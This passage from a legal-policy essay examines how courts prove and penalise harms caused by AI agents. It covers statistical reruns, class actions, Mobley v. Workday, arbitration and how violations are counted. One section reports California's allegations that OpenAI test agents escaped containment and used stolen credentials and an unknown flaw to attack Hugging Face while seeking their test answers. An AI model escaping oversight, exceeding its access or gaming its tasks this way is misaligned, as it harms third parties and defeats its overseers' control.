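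Courts could correct the incentives by dividing damages according to market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court considered a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that harmed their daughters decades later. The daughters usually couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court made each manufacturer pay in proportion to its share of the market. If Blue Bus paid 80% of the damages in every unexplained accident and its rivals paid the rest, each company would pay for roughly the harm it caused. Many US courts have refused to adopt this approach. In the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit found no basis for it in Texas law.

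### One defendant for every act

The gatecrasher problem disappears if one party is responsible for the whole crowd. If a school had brought all 1,000 spectators and agreed to pay for them, it would owe the price of the 501 unpaid tickets, and nobody would need to know who had climbed the fence. The same is true when the regulator in the running example seeks a penalty for the total number of violations. The firm answers for all its agents' actions, so it doesn't matter to the firm which ones were unlawful, provided that the penalty is the same for each violation.

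Basing the penalty on the total also gives the firm a reason to reduce its errors. If the firm halves its error rate, the next sample should contain about half as many violations, and the penalty should fall accordingly. The regulator has to prove how many violations occurred, not which particular actions were violations, and the sample is sensitive to that number in Enoch and colleagues' sense.

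The problem arises again when nobody knows whose agent acted. If one firm's agents make 80% of the purchases on a shopping site, and an untraceable agent places a fraudulent order there, the firm is in the same position as Blue Bus. The problem also arises when one customer wants a refund or a prosecutor brings a charge over a single act.

### Running the agent again

Suppose the insurer has lost its records of charges but still has the agent and a list of 20,000 customers who cancelled after midnight. Investigators pick 10,000 of those cancellations at random and run the agent once on each. The agent makes a wrongful charge 7,000 times.

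That is strong evidence for a penalty based on the total. It implies about 14,000 wrongful charges, with a margin of error of about 200, if the reruns match the original conditions closely. But it doesn't show that the agent charged any particular customer. If all 20,000 customers sued with no other evidence, each would have a 70% chance of being right. A court that looked only at the probability would let them all win, and the insurer would refund about 6,000 charges that it never made. If the rate were 40%, they would all lose, even though the agent had wrongly charged about 8,000 of them.

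The Fifth Circuit made a similar point in an asbestos case when it quoted a warning that population-based estimates "do not speak to a probability of causation in any one case". In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a UK asbestos case, Lord Rodger thought a court would need more than statistics to decide what had happened to an individual.

The reruns come closer to proof about an individual when the result never varies. If the agent makes the wrongful charge in all 10,000 reruns of one customer's cancellation, the defect and the circumstances together practically guarantee the result, which is the kind of causal link Thomson wanted. If it makes the charge in only 7,000, the outcome on the day depended partly on chance. The evidence would then look the same whether or not the agent had charged that customer, so it isn't sensitive to the fact in dispute.

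A customer usually has some evidence of her own, and reruns can help a court decide how much weight to give it. Suppose she says the insurer's agent promised that her policy covered flooding, and no transcript exists. Assume 90% of customers who heard such a promise would complain when the insurer refused to pay, and 1% of customers who heard no promise would mistakenly or dishonestly claim that they had.

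| Share of reruns in which the agent makes the promise | Chance that it made the promise to this customer, given her complaint |
|---|---|
| 70% | 99.5% |
| 3% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

A rate of 3% would prove nothing by itself, but it would make her account believable enough to win a civil case. The last row shows how the insurer could use the same method against her. If the agent makes the promise once in 10,000 runs, the calculation implies that almost everyone who complains is wrong, so an honest customer who did receive the promise would lose. A court should be wary of that result, because the 1% is a guess and the insurer could have kept a transcript. A screenshot would be much better evidence than any number of reruns.

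Criminal cases call for the most caution. Suppose a prosecutor charges a hospital over one false bill, and the hospital's agent chooses the false code in 96% of reruns. That evidence is as strong as the evidence against each prisoner in the yard. It shouldn't be enough to convict without the bill itself, though in practice the bill will usually exist. Reruns would then have a smaller role, such as showing that the false code was not a one-off glitch.

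US courts have made a similar distinction in sentencing, where the standard of proof is lower than at trial. In *United States v. Shonubi*, officers at a New York airport caught a man who had swallowed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist tested four of them to estimate the total weight, and the courts accepted that estimate. The man had also made seven earlier trips, and because larger amounts carry longer sentences, the trial judge estimated how much he had carried on those too. The judge first assumed that he had carried the same amount each time, and later used data on other smugglers caught at the airport. The Second Circuit rejected both estimates, in 1993 and 1997, because it wanted specific evidence of what this man had carried on those trips.

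By that reasoning, a prosecutor could probably extrapolate from some of the hospital's bills to others that the same version of the agent produced under the same instructions. Bills from an earlier version, or from another hospital's agent, would be more like the evidence about the other smugglers.

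## Can the people harmed bring their claims together?

A civil penalty goes to the state, so a regulator could win its case over the insurer's 182,500 wrongful charges and still leave every customer £40 short. The customers could sue, but no lawyer would take a case worth £40, and few people would spend a day in small claims court over it. Together, the charges come to £7.3 million a year, which is enough to justify a lawsuit.

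Larger losses can also go unclaimed if they cost too much to prove. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, notes that a $100,000 claim is worth bringing if the lawsuit costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000. Cases about algorithms tend to be expensive because they need technical experts and because companies fight hard to keep their systems secret. People who sue as a group can share those costs.

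### What a class action requires

In a US class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In a claim for damages, the result binds every member of the class who doesn't opt out, including people who never knew about the case. For that reason, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to certify the class first. The class must be too large for all its members to practically join one suit, and they must have at least one question in common. The people who bring the case must have claims typical of the class and be able to protect the other members' interests.

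A class seeking damages must also show that its common questions predominate over the individual ones, and that a class action is better than the alternatives. Judges look at which questions matter most to the outcome and would take up most of the trial, not just at how many there are of each kind. One common question is whether the insurer's agent misreads cancellations that arrive after midnight, and the answer would largely decide every customer's claim. An individual question is whether a particular customer renewed the policy the next day, but a search of the insurer's records could settle that in seconds. If the complaint were instead that the agent gave customers misleading advice, the court might have to read every conversation and determine whether each customer had relied on the advice.

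### Why AI makes claims both more and less alike

Wilf-Townsend argues that AI can make claims either easier or harder to combine. Claims become more alike when one system replaces many decision-makers. If a single algorithm, rather than managers in thousands of stores, had made Wal-Mart's pay and promotion decisions, experts could have tested it for bias once, and the result would have been relevant to every woman's claim.

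Lawsuits over prices already rely on this effect. Many landlords who used to set rents partly by phoning competitors turned to software from a company called RealPage, and tenants accused them of using it to collude. Doctors and hospitals made a similar accusation against MultiPlan, whose automated tool helps decide what health insurers pay them. An estimated 100,000 health plans use the tool, covering more than 60 million people. RealPage's co-defendants replied that the software only made recommendations, which each landlord could reject. If landlords often did reject them, the court would have to examine thousands of separate decisions.

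Claims become less alike when AI replaces a uniform policy with personal treatment. A brokerage that once gave every customer the same leaflet might now use a chatbot that has a different conversation with each one. Developers also build some randomness into language models, so the chatbot could steer two customers with identical finances towards different investments. Wilf-Townsend cautions against overstating this effect, since human brokers also say different things to different clients. AI makes a class harder to certify only if it adds variation that matters to the legal claim.

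AI can also help courts deal with differences between claims. Suppose a clinic negligently screens patients for cancer with a poor algorithm when a better one exists. Once experts have established that the better algorithm is sound, the court could run every patient's scan through it to see whom the clinic misdiagnosed, without an expert witness for each patient. Judges would have to accept a statistical tool as proof, and the Supreme Court's hostility to "Trial by Formula" suggests that some won't.

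### Two ways to write laws that suit a class

Legislatures can make class actions easier by placing liability on developers, because the developer trained the model once, while deployers and users each do something different with it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers of certain systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

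In a copyright case, a court may only need to search a list to decide whether a developer copied an author's book for training, but it may have to compare individual passages and consider what the user asked for to decide whether the model's output infringes the book. In 2025 a federal judge certified a class of authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. But Chang argues, in a note for a New York University law journal, that most such classes can't be certified if they seek compensation for actual losses, because of the rules on predominance and on standing, which requires a person who sues in federal court to have suffered a real injury.

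Wilf-Townsend also suggests dropping the need to prove what the AI caused. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant said that the pharmacy chain had used AI to assess applicants' honesty from video interviews, which he argued was an unlawful lie detector test under Massachusetts law. On his theory, CVS was liable to everyone who took the test, whatever the result. Illinois similarly lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent.

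Such rules work well with liability for developers, against whom causation is hardest to prove. But they can make a company pay far more than the harm it caused. Federal courts also limit them by requiring standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for the false label, because the agency had sent only their reports to other businesses.

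### A hundred rejections too many

Some harms can be detected only by looking at a group. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 applicants over 40. A fair process would have rejected about 400 of them, but the agent rejects 500. Chance would rarely move the number by more than about 30, so the extra 100 rejections are strong evidence of bias. But nobody can tell which 100 of the rejected applicants would have passed a fair screening.

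Each of the 500 rejected applicants has a 20% chance of being one of the 100. That falls well short of the civil standard of proof, so all 500 would lose if they sued separately. Running their applications through a fair model wouldn't identify the 100, because two equally fair models may reject different people.

The law could respond in several ways. Suppose that each wrongly rejected applicant lost $5,000, so the total harm is $500,000.

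| Rule | Applicants paid | Each receives | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each applicant must prove that bias caused the rejection | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| The court presumes that bias caused every rejection | 500 | $5,000 | $2.5 million |
| Everyone rejected shares the total harm equally | 500 | $1,000 | $500,000 |

The last rule makes the firm pay for exactly the harm it did, but 400 people receive money for a loss they didn't suffer, while the 100 who were harmed get only a fifth of what they lost. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed this approach decades ago for people exposed to toxic products. Wilf-Townsend thinks it could suit AI, though judges have been reluctant to adopt it without legislation.

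The ordinary rule can also make the firm pay too much, as in the earlier example of the insurer's lost records. If each rejected applicant were just over 50% likely to be a victim, all of them could win. Sharing the total seems better than either result, at least when nobody can identify the victims because of the system the firm chose.

There may also be cases where no individual has a claim at all. Wilf-Townsend imagines a company that trains a language model on thousands of little-known books and must give up any profit it made from them. Removing all the books would ruin the model, but removing any one would make no difference, so no author could show that the company had profited from their book. Courts generally don't let a class win what none of its members could claim alone, so a legislature might have to create a new kind of claim for the group.

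### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used the software. He alleges that Workday's AI has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*, Mobley and the four applicants who first joined him say they submitted more than 3,000 applications and received some rejections within minutes or in the middle of the night. The timing suggests that those rejections were automated, but not that they were biased.

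In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers because its tools allegedly took part in choosing whom to reject. Under her ruling, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, a company that makes a spreadsheet isn't responsible if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). At this stage, Mobley only had to make a plausible case that the applicants were similarly situated, not show that common questions predominated. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period and that hundreds of millions of people might join.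 Judge Lin answered that the large number of people allegedly discriminated against was no reason not to notify them.

Judge Lin's order also offers a way around the problem of the 100 unknown victims. She treated the injury as having to compete "on unequal footing", rather than as losing the job. On that view, all 1,000 applicants in the example suffered the same injury, including those who got through. This is enough for a court to order an end to the practice, but an applicant who wants damages may still have to show that they were qualified. She suggested that a trial could decide liability for the whole group first, then damages individually.

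Only a little over 15,000 people have opted in. The number eligible is unknown, because one person can account for hundreds of applications and not every employer had turned on the AI features. The process was also demanding. To protect Workday's customer list, the court proposed in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* that applicants type in employers' names rather than choose them from a list. The deadline to opt in was 7 March 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the applicants' lawyers, Wiggins Childs.

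In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify full class actions, which would include people automatically and cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminates.

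Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. This proves little, because most applications fail at any employer. The plaintiffs say Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. That is about 13 applications per offer. A more useful comparison would be whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the AI was on than where it was off.

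The plaintiffs may be unable to make that comparison. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Judge Lin's court refused to make Workday hand over applicant data that belongs to its customers, the employers. It also ruled that Workday's lawyers can keep one set of its bias tests confidential. If hundreds of companies each hold part of the data, a harm that shows up only across a group will go undetected.

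The age claim also has a legal weakness. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held. But in June 2026 the court let the plaintiffs keep claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, so the case may not depend entirely on how judges read the federal statute.

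### Arbitration clauses

Many customers can't join a class action because they have agreed to a clause in a company's terms that sends disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Hardly anyone would go to arbitration over $30.22, so these clauses can end small claims. In the UK, such a clause can't bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

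Customers must still have had fair notice of the clause. Bot Mutiny also reports that a US judge refused to order arbitration in a lawsuit over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, an AI subscription, because the sign-up page didn't make its terms conspicuous enough. It is less clear what counts as fair notice when a personal agent signs up for its owner, since the agent may read all the terms without the owner seeing any of them.

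Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which thousands of customers or workers file individual claims at once. The company usually pays most of the fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 users of its Echo speakers filed claims.

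If 5,000 of the insurer's customers filed claims at the per-claim fee DoorDash faced, the insurer would owe $9.5 million in fees before anyone had decided whether a single £40 charge was wrongful. It would face that pressure whether or not the claims had merit. AI will probably make such claims cheaper to prepare. Companies have responded to mass claims with rules for deciding them in batches, like those the court rejected in *Heckman v. Live Nation*.

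Public enforcement avoids the problem, because an agency never agreed to arbitrate. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, seek compensation for an employee who had signed an arbitration agreement. But an agency's priorities can change. The EEOC supported Mobley early in his case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

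Private lawyers have their own limits. After the judge accused Mobley's lawyers of unreasonable delays, they said in January 2026 that they were in talks with the AARP Foundation and others about joining the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

### Paying people nobody can identify

A judge must approve any settlement as fair, and class members often have to fill in a claim form, which a specialist company checks, before they are paid. Most people never send the form. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that, in the typical consumer settlement it studied, 9% of those who received notice made a claim. If the insurer's customers claimed at the same rate and the insurer kept the unclaimed money, it would pay £657,000 of the £7.3 million.

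Claim forms also attract people who aren't owed anything, and AI makes it easy to fill out the forms in bulk. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Clamps Down on En Masse Class Claims* (2023) describes an early dispute over using AI to gather such claims.

The insurer's customers shouldn't have to fill out a claim form. The insurer knows which cards its agent charged and when each customer cancelled, so a court could order it to refund the cards directly. The insurer's log would be more reliable than customers' memories, and the refund would reach people who never noticed the charge.

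Where the log can't identify the victims, a court could divide the money among everyone who might be one, as in the example of the 500 rejected applicants. Dividing the money stops making sense when the shares are tiny. Google once agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a privacy case on behalf of about 129 million people. After legal fees, each would have received about four cents, so the settlement gave the money to six organisations that work on internet privacy. Lawyers call this *cy près* ("as near as possible"). It stops the company from keeping the money, but the victims get nothing directly, and their lawyers may care little about where the money goes.

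Another option is to benefit future customers, for instance by making the insurer cut its prices until it has given back £7.3 million. If most customers stay for years, many of the people who were wrongly charged would benefit. But customers who left because of the charges would get nothing, and the lower prices might win the insurer new business.

### Representative actions in Europe

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved consumer groups and public bodies sue on consumers' behalf to stop an unlawful practice and obtain refunds. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including data protection law and the AI Act. Each country decides whether its own consumers must opt in, but consumers living in another country must always do so. The loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak cases and probably some good ones.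 The directive protects only consumers, so it would be little use to a rejected job applicant like Mobley.

The UK allows opt-out class actions for damages only in competition cases. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a campaigner tried to claim the same sum for each of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent. The Supreme Court stopped the claim because data protection law at the time required proof of the damage each person suffered.

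## How should penalties be set when violations run to thousands or millions?

A regulator that wins a case over AI agents will often ask for a civil penalty for each violation. Statutes usually set the amount per violation, but many leave judges to decide what counts as one violation. That decision hardly matters when a shopkeeper puts up three misleading signs, but when hundreds of agents act for several days, it can move the penalty from a few thousand dollars to more than a billion.

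### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their test tasks.

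The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when experimenting with new models, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It has also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

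California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, as Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) adds that, according to the state, agents had uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May and June, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki.

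California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people by promising that its tests took place under strict control. The second claim is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers the community. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

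OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. But the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

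At $2,500 per violation, the penalty depends almost entirely on the unit.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control during testing | About 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action in the attack | About 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each action, if every agent had taken 1,000 | 700,000 | $1.75 billion |

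The last row is hypothetical, since the alleged total is about 25 actions per agent. Every figure could double because California has named two OpenAI organisations as defendants.

Counting agents or actions makes the penalty depend on engineering choices that make no difference to the victim. If one agent had carried out the whole attack, the penalty counted by agents would be $2,500, but Hugging Face would have been no better off. Counting by actions would favour developers whose agents did the most damage in the fewest steps.

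### How courts have counted

California's courts decide what counts as one violation case by case, and they usually look for a connection to what the defendant stood to gain. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a real estate agent had placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers on eight occasions. The prosecutor wanted to count violations by circulation. The court calculated that the advertising in the *Los Angeles Times* alone could then lead to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each of two statutes, which would violate due process. It settled on at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it.

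Later courts have counted more violations where a firm aimed its message at particular people. For example, when a lawyer mailed misleading offers to homeowners, the court counted every letter as a violation, whether or not anyone opened it.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to surgical mesh. The company's instructions and advertising had concealed serious risks from doctors and patients. The trial judge counted every misleading communication, found 275,195 violations of two statutes, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of almost $344 million. Johnson & Johnson argued that the judge should have counted days instead, or based the number on how many women had needed another operation. The appeals court rejected both methods because the company had directed each communication at doctors or patients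 who might use the product.

By this reasoning, each of the insurer's wrongful charges would count separately, since each brings in £40. The reasoning fits OpenAI's agents less well, because nobody has suggested that OpenAI earned anything from the 9,000th step of a break-in. Its public promises about safety look more like the newspaper advertisement, and the state might have to estimate how many Californians read them.

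In the mesh case, the state could also estimate how many times Johnson & Johnson had repeated a message, but only if it had shown what the message said. The company couldn't say how many brochures it had distributed in California, so the court accepted an accountant's estimate based partly on one salesperson's history. But the court struck out nearly $42 million in penalties for conversations with doctors because nobody had shown what the sales staff said. A firm whose AI sales agent keeps no transcripts might benefit from the same rule.

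Illinois changed how it counts violations of its biometric privacy law after a court ruling showed how large damages could grow. The law allows damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's highest court held that the company broke the law each time an employee scanned a fingerprint, not just the first time. White Castle estimated its possible liability to about 9,500 workers at more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, which would reduce that to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million.

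Counting the people affected works for many violations by AI agents. If the insurer's agent retries a declined card four times, the customer has only one grievance. Two wrongful charges in different months are harder to handle this way, because the customer loses £40 each time, but a law that counted only people would add no penalty for the second charge. The completed transaction is probably the best unit to count when an agent takes money.

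### Robocalls

Automated phone calls are the closest precedent for AI agents, because a machine can repeat the same violation millions of times for almost nothing. In 2009 the US government and four states sued Dish Network, a satellite television company, over telemarketing calls that it and its retailers had made. Easterbrook (2020), in *United States of America v. DISH Network L.L.C*, puts the number of violations at more than 65 million and the penalty at $280 million, or about $4.30 per violation.

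The appeals court agreed that Dish was liable but sent the penalty back to be recalculated. The trial judge had based it on what Dish could afford, using a fifth of one year's profits. Easterbrook wanted the court to start from the harm and multiply it, because many violations escape detection. Dish paid $210 million, according to the Justice Department, eleven years after the case began.

*Wakefield v ViSalus* (2022) involved fewer calls but produced a much larger award. ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, used recorded calls to try to win back lapsed customers and promoters. A jury counted 1,850,440 unlawful calls. The robocall statute sets damages of at least $500 per call, so the total was $925,220,000. At the same rate, 65 million calls would cost $32.5 billion.

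The difference is that California's $2,500 is a maximum, so a judge who counts a very large number of violations can set a small penalty for each. The judge in the ViSalus case had to award at least $500 per call. Congress probably chose that minimum to make it worthwhile for one person to sue over one call. It makes much less sense when a class action combines nearly two million calls.

In 2020 an Australian court approved a penalty against the bank Westpac that was far below the statutory maximum. Westpac had admitted more than 23 million breaches of money-laundering rules. In most cases, it was late to report an international transfer that its systems should have reported automatically. The maximum penalty was at least A$17 million per breach, or more than A$390 trillion in total. The agreed penalty was A$1.3 billion, about A$57 per breach. When there are this many breaches, the count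 is little help in setting the penalty, and the parties have to settle on a sensible total some other way.

### When a total becomes unconstitutional

ViSalus argued that the total was unconstitutional but didn't dispute the $500. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the total was "so severe and oppressive" that it violated due process. The test comes from *St. Louis, I.M. & S. Railway v. Williams* (1919), as LexBlog explains. In that case a railway overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty payable to each, more than 100 times the loss.

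A penalty can therefore greatly exceed the harm, but nobody knows by how much when there are a million violations. According to JD Supra, the Ninth Circuit expected few challenges to such penalties to succeed. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have rarely considered the limit. The title of Klotz (2024), *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, suggests that a later ruling in the ViSalus case avoided the question.

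Penalties paid to the government must also satisfy the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court asked whether a forfeiture was grossly disproportional to the offence. California's courts consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between harm and penalty, penalties under similar laws, and ability to pay. Most of these factors weighed against Johnson & Johnson. The trial judge had found that it deliberately concealed risks for almost twenty years, some patients suffered permanent injuries, and even the original penalty was under half a percent of the company's net worth.

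The insurer would have a better argument. A penalty of $2,500 for a charge of about $50 (roughly £40) is 50 times the harm, and the cause may be a defect that nobody had noticed. The insurer's weakest point would be the number of charges. Easterbrook wrote, in a line the California Court of Appeal later quoted, that such a company "can't complain about the consequences of its own extensive misconduct". That is persuasive when managers choose to make each extra call, but less so when one faulty line in an agent's instructions produces 15,000 violations.

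Legislatures can avoid the constitutional question by capping the total. Olshan Law's *TCPA Judgment of $925 Million Reversed over Fairness Considerations* contrasts the robocall statute, which has no cap, with the federal debt collection law, which limits class-action damages to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. For the 182,500 violations in the running example, $500,000 would be $2.74 per violation. A cap that low would let the firm keep most of the money, and once a firm had reached the cap, further violations would add nothing to what it owed.

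### Why a penalty may have to exceed the harm

The economist Gary Becker offered a way to choose the amount in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that people compare what they gain from an offence with its expected cost, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied similar reasoning to civil cases in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). If a violation causes harm h, and the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it is p, then:

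penalty = h / p

Suppose a regulator catches one in 50 of the insurer's wrongful charges. Each charge does $50 of harm, so the penalty for each one caught should be $2,500, which is also California's maximum. Over a year the regulator would catch 3,650 of the 182,500 violations and collect about $9.1 million, equal to the harm from all of them.

The firm then has the right incentive to prevent mistakes. If better testing would halve its violations, saving about $4.6 million in penalties, the firm would pay $3 million for it but not $6 million. On this theory, it shouldn't pay $6 million, because the testing would cost more than the customer losses it would prevent.

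Many people will object to that last step, since it lets a firm break the law as long as it pays. The objection is strongest for deliberate violations. A firm that knowingly charges people for cancelled policies produces nothing of value, so there is no reason to let it keep any of the gain. Polinsky and Shavell allow for higher damages when society gives no weight to the wrongdoer's benefit from the act. The theory is more attractive for accidental errors, because no amount of testing will make an agent perfect.

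Becker's argument also implies that, if only the expected cost of a violation matters, a regulator can save money by halving its inspectors and doubling the fine. With AI agents the savings would be small, because software can read logs cheaply. Rare, enormous penalties also fall on a few unlucky firms, some of which can't pay them.

### Multiplying or extrapolating

The penalty multiplier makes up for violations that nobody catches. A regulator that estimates the total number of violations from a sample has, in effect, caught them all, so it no longer needs most of the multiplier. If it bases the penalty on the estimated total and also applies the full multiplier, it punishes the firm twice for the same undetected violations.

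| Method | Violations charged | Amount each | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge those caught, with a multiplier of 50 | 3,650 | $2,500 | $9.1 million |
| Charge the estimated total, without a multiplier | 182,500 | $50 | $9.1 million |
| Charge the estimated total at the higher rate | 182,500 | $2,500 | $456 million |
| Charge the lower bound at the higher rate | About 113,500 | $2,500 | $284 million |

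The last row uses the lower bound of 311 violations a day, assuming the regulator drew its 100,000 actions from the whole year. The resulting penalty is still 31 times the harm, so using the lower bound matters much less than the choice of rate.

California's two penalty provisions date from 1965 and 1972, when a prosecutor could hope to document only a small share of a large firm's violations. Legislatures that let regulators extrapolate the number of violations should lower the penalty for each one, or at least tell judges to consider how the violations were counted.

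The penalty may still need a multiplier, because a sample covers only the firms that a regulator examines. If the regulator examines one in five comparable firms each year and the rest escape, the penalty under the theory should be five times the harm, or about $46 million.

The chance of detection also depends on how often a defect causes harm. Suppose each wrongly charged customer has a one-in-50 chance of prompting an investigation, and investigators then search the log for every similar charge. A defect that affects 15,000 customers is almost certain to be detected. One that affects ten has only an 18% chance of detection, so the penalty for it should be about five and a half times the harm. Rare violations should therefore carry a higher penalty relative to the harm than frequent ones, contrary to the usual instinct.

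The same formula implies other adjustments. A firm that deletes its logs should pay a higher multiple of the harm, because it lowers the chance of detection. A firm that reports its own defect has made detection certain, so it should pay only for the harm. Refunds should count toward the amount a firm owes. If the insurer has already returned $9.1 million to its customers, a $9.1 million penalty makes it pay for the harm twice.

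The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of harm, and a firm's mistakes don't always have a price as obvious as £40. A court would struggle to value a leaked medical file. It would find it even harder to value the hours that Hugging Face's engineers, and everyone else who had to check their systems, spent on the July attack.

### Days, profits and turnover

Legislatures can set a penalty without counting acts. The table compares three ways of doing so with a count of violations in the running example. It assumes that the insurer has yearly turnover of $2 billion and that its violations come from a dozen defects, each causing at least one violation every day.

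| Basis | Example | Penalty for the year | If the firm halves its violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | $2,500 for each | $456 million | $228 million |
| Days | $250,000 a day for each defect | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion, if every defect still occurs daily |
| Gain | Three times what the firm gained | $27 million | $14 million |
| Turnover | Up to 3% | Up to $60 million | Up to $60 million |

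The daily rate comes from a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the US Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October. The bill's wording doesn't settle how to count violations. If a court treated every wrongful charge as a separate violation lasting one day, the insurer would face up to $45.6 billion in penalties.

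Daily penalties work best for a failure that continues until somebody fixes it, such as missing logs or a known defect. They encourage quick repair more directly than penalties based on the number of past violations. Counting the days from when the firm learns of the defect would avoid punishing it for days when it had no reason to act, but would also discourage it from looking for defects.

Penalties based on gain make breaking the law unprofitable. Under Australian consumer law, the maximum penalty for a company is the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach, or, if a court can't work out the benefit, 30% of turnover during the breach. But some violations bring no gain, such as sending a medical file to the wrong inbox. California's demand for OpenAI's profits may run into a similar difficulty, because it is hard to work out what a company earned from a test that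 went wrong.

The EU's AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and at €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large firms and the lower for small ones. Officials then set each fine within the cap, considering factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected.

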